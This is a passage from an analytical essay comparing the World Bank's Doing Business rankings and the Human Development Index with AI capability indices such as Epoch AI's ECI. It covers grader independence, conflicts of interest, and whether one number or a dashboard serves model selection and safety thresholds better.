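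Independence is also a concern in grading. Artificial Analysis splits the judging of work on AA-Briefcase among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias, but it also ranks all three companies. Suppose each judge inflates the pass rate of its own company's models by 6 percentage points. If each judges a third of the checks, those models gain 2 points on average, while a model from a fourth company gains nothing.

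### When a low score is convenient

Some companies now use capability indices internally. Anthropic has adapted the Epoch AI index, adding its own benchmarks, and used its version to help assess Claude Mythos Preview. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's published scores.

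This makes a company both the publisher and one of those ranked. Governments wanted high Doing Business scores, but a developer may prefer a low capability score if a high one leads to stricter safety measures or a delayed release. There is no evidence that Anthropic has adjusted its index for this reason. But outsiders can't recalculate an index that consists mostly of internal benchmarks, so a company that bases safety decisions on such an index should let independent auditors recalculate it.

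### Safeguards for capability indices

Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank keep rankings within the team until the report was final, and protect the team from senior managers, from member countries and from colleagues who sold advice. A capability index needs similar barriers. Its staff shouldn't show developers their ranks before publication or sell them advice on raising their scores. If a developer finds an error, the publisher should apply the correction to every model and record who asked for it.

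Funding can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and admitted it should have been more open about the arrangement. Publishers who depend on developers for early access to models have a similar conflict, even if the developers don't pay them.

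Publishers should also announce new methods before they know who will benefit. In 2019, Djankov introduced a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors only weeks before publication, after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank later called the change technically sound, but the timing made it look suspicious. Artificial Analysis could publish the benchmarks and weights for a new version of its index before running any models on it, and keep the tasks secret so that developers couldn't use the notice period to practise on them.

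Morck and Shou's audit is a good precedent for checking private tests, because the Bank gave them unpublished questionnaires. An auditor of a capability index could choose a sample of models, inspect the tasks and the graded answers, and recalculate the scores. The audit should cover the latest version and include some models that the publisher didn't choose. Publishers can also release old tasks once they have replaced them.

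Lastly, they should explain each change in rank. India rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition of Doing Business, and the Bank celebrated the 30-place jump in a press release. The Center for Global Development found that the Bank had since revised the 2017 data. The revised data would have put India 123rd that year, so seven of the 30 places came from comparing old figures with revised ones. When the Center's Justin Sandefur applied a more consistent method over several years, much of India's rise disappeared, though he accepted that the country had made real reforms.

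A capability index could publish the same kind of breakdown. In this invented example, a company's best model is 4th in March, and by September the company has a new model in 3rd place:

| Calculation | Company's rank | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| As published in March | 4th | |
| After correcting errors in the March results | 5th | −1 (data revision) |
| With the new benchmarks and weights | 8th | −3 (method) |
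| After adding other companies' new models | 11th | −3 (competitors) |
| After adding the company's own new model | 3rd | +8 (own performance) |

The headline gain of one place is the net result of a gain of eight and losses totalling seven. The publisher should fix the order of the steps in advance, because changing the order can change the breakdown when the calculation uses ranks. The calculation is simpler for a single AI model with unchanged weights than for a country, because any change in the model's score must come from new data or a new method.

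## When is a single number better than a set of separate ones?

When the World Bank replaced Doing Business with B-READY, it kept publishing separate scores but stopped combining them. A set of measurements shown side by side is called a dashboard. People had long argued over whether to combine such measurements, and two economists behind the Human Development Index (HDI) disagreed about it from the start.

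### The case for one number

Amartya Sen helped to devise the HDI, but he was sceptical at first. In the *Human Development Report 1999*, he recalled telling Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who founded the reports, that a crude index couldn't capture something as complex as human development. Ul Haq replied that people would look respectfully at many tables and then go back to gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP, because it was convenient. He wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" that reflected more of how people live. Sen later conceded that ul Haq had been right.

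*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that governments and experts consulted for the UN's current work on alternatives to GDP also warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default.

The HDI got attention, but it is less clear that the attention changed policy. Ravallion quotes the economist T. N. Srinivasan, who wrote in 1994 that people had known about Sri Lanka's long lives and high literacy well before the first HDI, and that other poor countries had not demonstrably learned from them. Ravallion thinks countries have learned more from each other than Srinivasan suggests, but mainly by copying particular policies, such as Mexico's cash payments to poor families.

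Another argument for a single number is that decisions require a summary. If health improves and air quality gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. A company that can buy only one AI model has to weigh each model's strengths against its weaknesses, whether or not it writes down the weights.

The statistical argument for a single number applies when the components measure the same thing. Suppose one model is truly 3 percentage points better than another on each of nine benchmarks, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The better model will score higher on any one benchmark about 66% of the time, and on the average of all nine about 90% of the time. The weaker model will lead on three of the nine benchmarks on average, and readers of a dashboard that shows the results separately may mistake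 those leads for real strengths.

### The case against

Critics object that an index hides value judgements. Ravallion's most striking example is the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. A child's death in the household counts for one sixth, and each of six poor living conditions counts for one eighteenth. The death therefore counts as much as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking basic possessions such as a radio, telephone or bicycle combined. Few people would accept that trade-off if they saw it written out. Ravallion quotes a warning by Eric Marlier and Anthony Atkinson that adopting an index may "conceal the resolution of what is at heart a political problem".

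But dashboards contain value judgements too. Someone chooses what to include, and readers apply their own weights, which nobody else can inspect. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP points out that building an index makes the trade-offs more explicit. This seems right if the builder publishes the trade-offs that the weights imply as well as the weights themselves. A weight of one sixth for child mortality may look uncontroversial to readers who haven't been told what the index treats as equal to a child's death.

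A stronger objection is that an index loses the information needed for action. Suppose 60% of households in one district are poor and 10% lack basic services, while in another district 10% are poor and 60% lack services. Both districts average 35%, so the average doesn't show which one needs cash and which needs services. A government that can offer cash to one district and services to the other will reach 60% of households in each if it matches them correctly, but only 10% if it swaps them. Ravallion therefore prefers separate measurements for this kind of decision, and doubts that adding them up serves any policy purpose.

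Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi made a similar point in their 2009 report on measuring economic performance and social progress. They compared a single index to a car gauge that adds the speed to the remaining fuel. The driver needs both facts but can't tell from the sum whether to slow down or refuel. The report did ask statistical offices to provide the data others would need to build quality-of-life indices, so it wasn't against all aggregation. Sen's two positions are compatible because ul Haq wanted to draw attention away from GNP, while a driver needs to know what to do next.

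The publisher can release both the index and its components, as UNDP does. This answers the objection for anyone who looks at the components, but it doesn't help much if ministers and journalists only look at the rank.

Finally, a single number can look more precise than it is. Ravallion describes a study by Bjørn Høyland, Kalle Moene and Fredrik Willumsen that used a statistical model to estimate the uncertainty in Doing Business ranks. Georgia ranked 18th, with a 95% interval from 11th to 59th, and Mauritius ranked 27th, with an interval from 16th to 77th. The model could separate the best countries from the worst, but not most of those in between, so the three economists recommended publishing broad groups of countries.

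*Pointing the way* (El Kotob, 2025) defends indices by comparing them to a passer-by who points towards the road to Dubai, helping the traveller even though the angle isn't exactly right. The comparison is fair when the components of an index move in the same direction. But if health is improving and incomes are falling, the weights determine whether the index rises or falls, so even its general direction may be wrong.

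False precision is also the easiest of these problems to fix, because a builder can publish intervals or groups. Separate components need them just as much, since each is usually noisier than a good average.

### The UN's unfinished headline number

In May 2026, the UN's expert group, which included Stiglitz, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. They range from healthy life expectancy and homicides to loneliness and greenhouse gas emissions. The group also recommended developing a few headline numbers, but its members couldn't agree on any.

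One of two proposed options adjusts household income per head for inequality, raising it in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in those that are less equal. In an invented version, income is multiplied by (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G*ref), where *G* is the Gini index of inequality and the reference value is 0.36. A country with $20,000 per head and a Gini of 0.30 gets $21,875, while a country with $22,000 and a Gini of 0.45 gets $18,906, so the more equal country moves ahead. This method needs only data that most countries have, but it leaves out health and the environment.

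The other option also reduces a country's figure when its health, environment or other results fall below a benchmark such as the median. The group wants the size of these reductions to reflect people's preferences. Researchers have estimated suitable weights for life expectancy but not for some of the other dimensions, so it is understandable that the group didn't choose between the options.

The dashboard was hard to keep short. A UN event in October 2025 had called for 15 to 20 indicators, but the final list has about 30. The United Kingdom tracks 59. Adding an indicator to a dashboard doesn't formally take anything away from the others, so its designers are under less pressure to decide what matters most.

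Governments haven't settled the question either. A September paper summarising more than 160 submissions found views divided between using no headline number, a few headline numbers and a single composite index (United Nations, 2026). In November, the diplomats leading the process released a roadmap towards a General Assembly resolution.

### Is an index either redundant or misleading?

Another argument is meant to show that an index is a bad idea whatever the data look like. If the components are strongly correlated, the index adds little information beyond any one of them. If they are weakly correlated, the index is misleading because it combines largely unrelated things.

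The economist Mark McGillivray made the first half of this argument in a 1991 article, asking in its subtitle whether the HDI was "yet another redundant composite development indicator". He compared the HDI with its components and with GNP per head, and concluded that it showed nothing about differences between countries that existing measures couldn't.

Later data support him on the correlations. In the 2009 HDI, GDP per head had an effective importance of 0.84, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 with the index if the relationship is linear. Even with a correlation that high, if both measures follow normal distributions, the two ranks of a country near the middle of a list of 142 will typically differ by about 20 places. Ul Haq wanted people to notice countries like Sri Lanka, which did much better on health and schooling than on income.

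Ravallion gives two examples of how highly correlated indices can still lead to large differences for individual countries. The 2010 HDI and his alternative version have a correlation of 0.98, yet his version moves New Zealand from 3rd to 18th and Qatar from 38th to 3rd. The World Bank's two indices of borrowers' policies, one with equal weights and one with extra weight on governance, have a correlation of 0.96. But the Bank's formula for cheap loans raises the index to roughly the fifth power, so a country with a 4% higher index gets about 22% more money per head. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight on governance changed the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries.

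These examples show that two correlated measures aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that the index is better. To show that, the builder still has to justify the weights. This is easy if the components are all effects of one hidden quantity. Strong correlations are then expected, and averaging removes some of the noise. In that case, what McGillivray called redundancy is an advantage.

The second half of the argument doesn't hold in general. A family's rent and its spending on shoes may be uncorrelated, but their total still helps show whether the family can pay its bills. The total is meaningful because a dollar spent on either reduces the family's budget by the same amount. Weak correlations are a problem when the weights are arbitrary, because other weights would produce a quite different ranking, as in the university rankings.

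### How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median for pairs within the same category, such as mathematics, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different categories. Epoch cites this correlation as a reason for building the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

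It also warns that these correlations depend on which models are in the data. Suppose a score is the sum of general capability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skills have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 15 points among models from several years, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9. If it has a standard deviation of 5 points among this year's leading models, the correlation is 0.5. A second benchmark can therefore add little to a study of progress over several years but still help someone choose among today's leading models.

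Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component explained about half of the variance and gave similar positive weights to its main benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. Epoch filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably strengthened this component a little, because a filled-in score doesn't reflect what is unusual about a model.

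The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks that involve using a computer and less well at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that companies have to work on each ability separately. The remaining components were consistent with noise.

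Newer results show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the advantage in software had lasted through most generations of Claude, while the gap in mathematics might be narrowing. The mathematics gap is only a fraction of an ECI point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A single number looks much less adequate when the comparison includes people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the hard science questions in GPQA. Many AI models do the opposite. A single scale can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

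A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each model, and each of nine groups of people, four abilities instead of one:

- fluid intelligence, which mainly reflects abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, which mainly reflect long practical tasks
- performance on older question-and-answer tests

The model with several abilities predicts left-out scores clearly better than a version with one. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker, and the fit didn't settle on one set of abilities until its builders added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The data show fairly convincingly that one dimension isn't enough once people are included, but they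 show much less about how many dimensions there are or what to call them.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine separate scales, including language, social interaction, problem solving, vision and manipulation of objects, with no overall score. The OECD didn't try to derive these scales from benchmark data. Each has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. Experts placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Separate scales help show which jobs AI could affect, because a job that requires skilled hands doesn't become automatable when AI gets better at language. But five levels are too coarse to show a year's progress on many tasks, and the ratings from late 2024 are already badly out of date.

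Separate scales also don't fix poor tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that benchmarks often don't measure what their names suggest, and that testing a model once, mostly on text, reveals little about how it will work with people and other systems. If no coding benchmark tests whether people can maintain the code, a coding score won't measure that either, whether it is reported separately or averaged with other scores.

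### Following a trend

A single number works best for tracking progress over several years. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a dashboard of separate benchmarks would consist of short series. General capability also accounts for most of the difference between models released years apart.

The ECI's main weakness is its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. A rise from 150 to 160 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 140 in any way that matters outside the tests. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear in theory, but that other things people care about may not be linearly related to ECI scores.

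One way to check what a rise in an index means in practice is to compare the index with a measure in ordinary units. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR. If that relationship changes, a steady rise in the ECI will mean something different. Finding out whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at coding requires other data because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch's method makes the separate indices for the two fields rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

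### Choosing a model

For choosing a model, a general index is useful mainly for making a shortlist. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A software company that looked only at the general index would have picked the model that did worse on software engineering.

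A company that chooses a model by its ECI could miss a good specialised one, since a model with a low ECI can still be very capable in one field. If the company knows what the model will do, it can weight the components accordingly. This still produces a single number, but the weights now have a meaning, such as the share of the company's tasks that are coding tasks.

### Setting a threshold

A single number is attractive for laws and safety policies because they often need a clear limit, but an average is a poor way to show that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores on ten abilities and requires extra safeguards if the result is above 64%. Model X scores 60% on nine of them and 95% on hacking, for an average of 63.5%. Model Y scores 65% on everything. Y needs the extra safeguards and X does not, although X is much more dangerous.

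The ECI could miss such a model even more easily, because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A model could become far better at breaking into computers without its general score changing. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used it to compare models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. This lag gives a regulator a rough idea of how long a new level of hacking ability takes to become available to anyone.

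Regulators can still use composite scores, such as the Cyber ECI. Averaging several hacking tests reduces noise in the estimate of one danger, but including poetry in the average would let weak poetry offset dangerous hacking. Similarly, the UN's expert group kept separate indicators for environmental limits because growth in other kinds of wealth could hide damage to nature. Even within cybersecurity, a regulator should look at the highest individual results as well as the average.

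An overall score can still help decide which models need closer examination. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses computing power in a similar way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A capability index could be used the same way, provided a high score leads to specific tests and a low score doesn't exempt a model from them.
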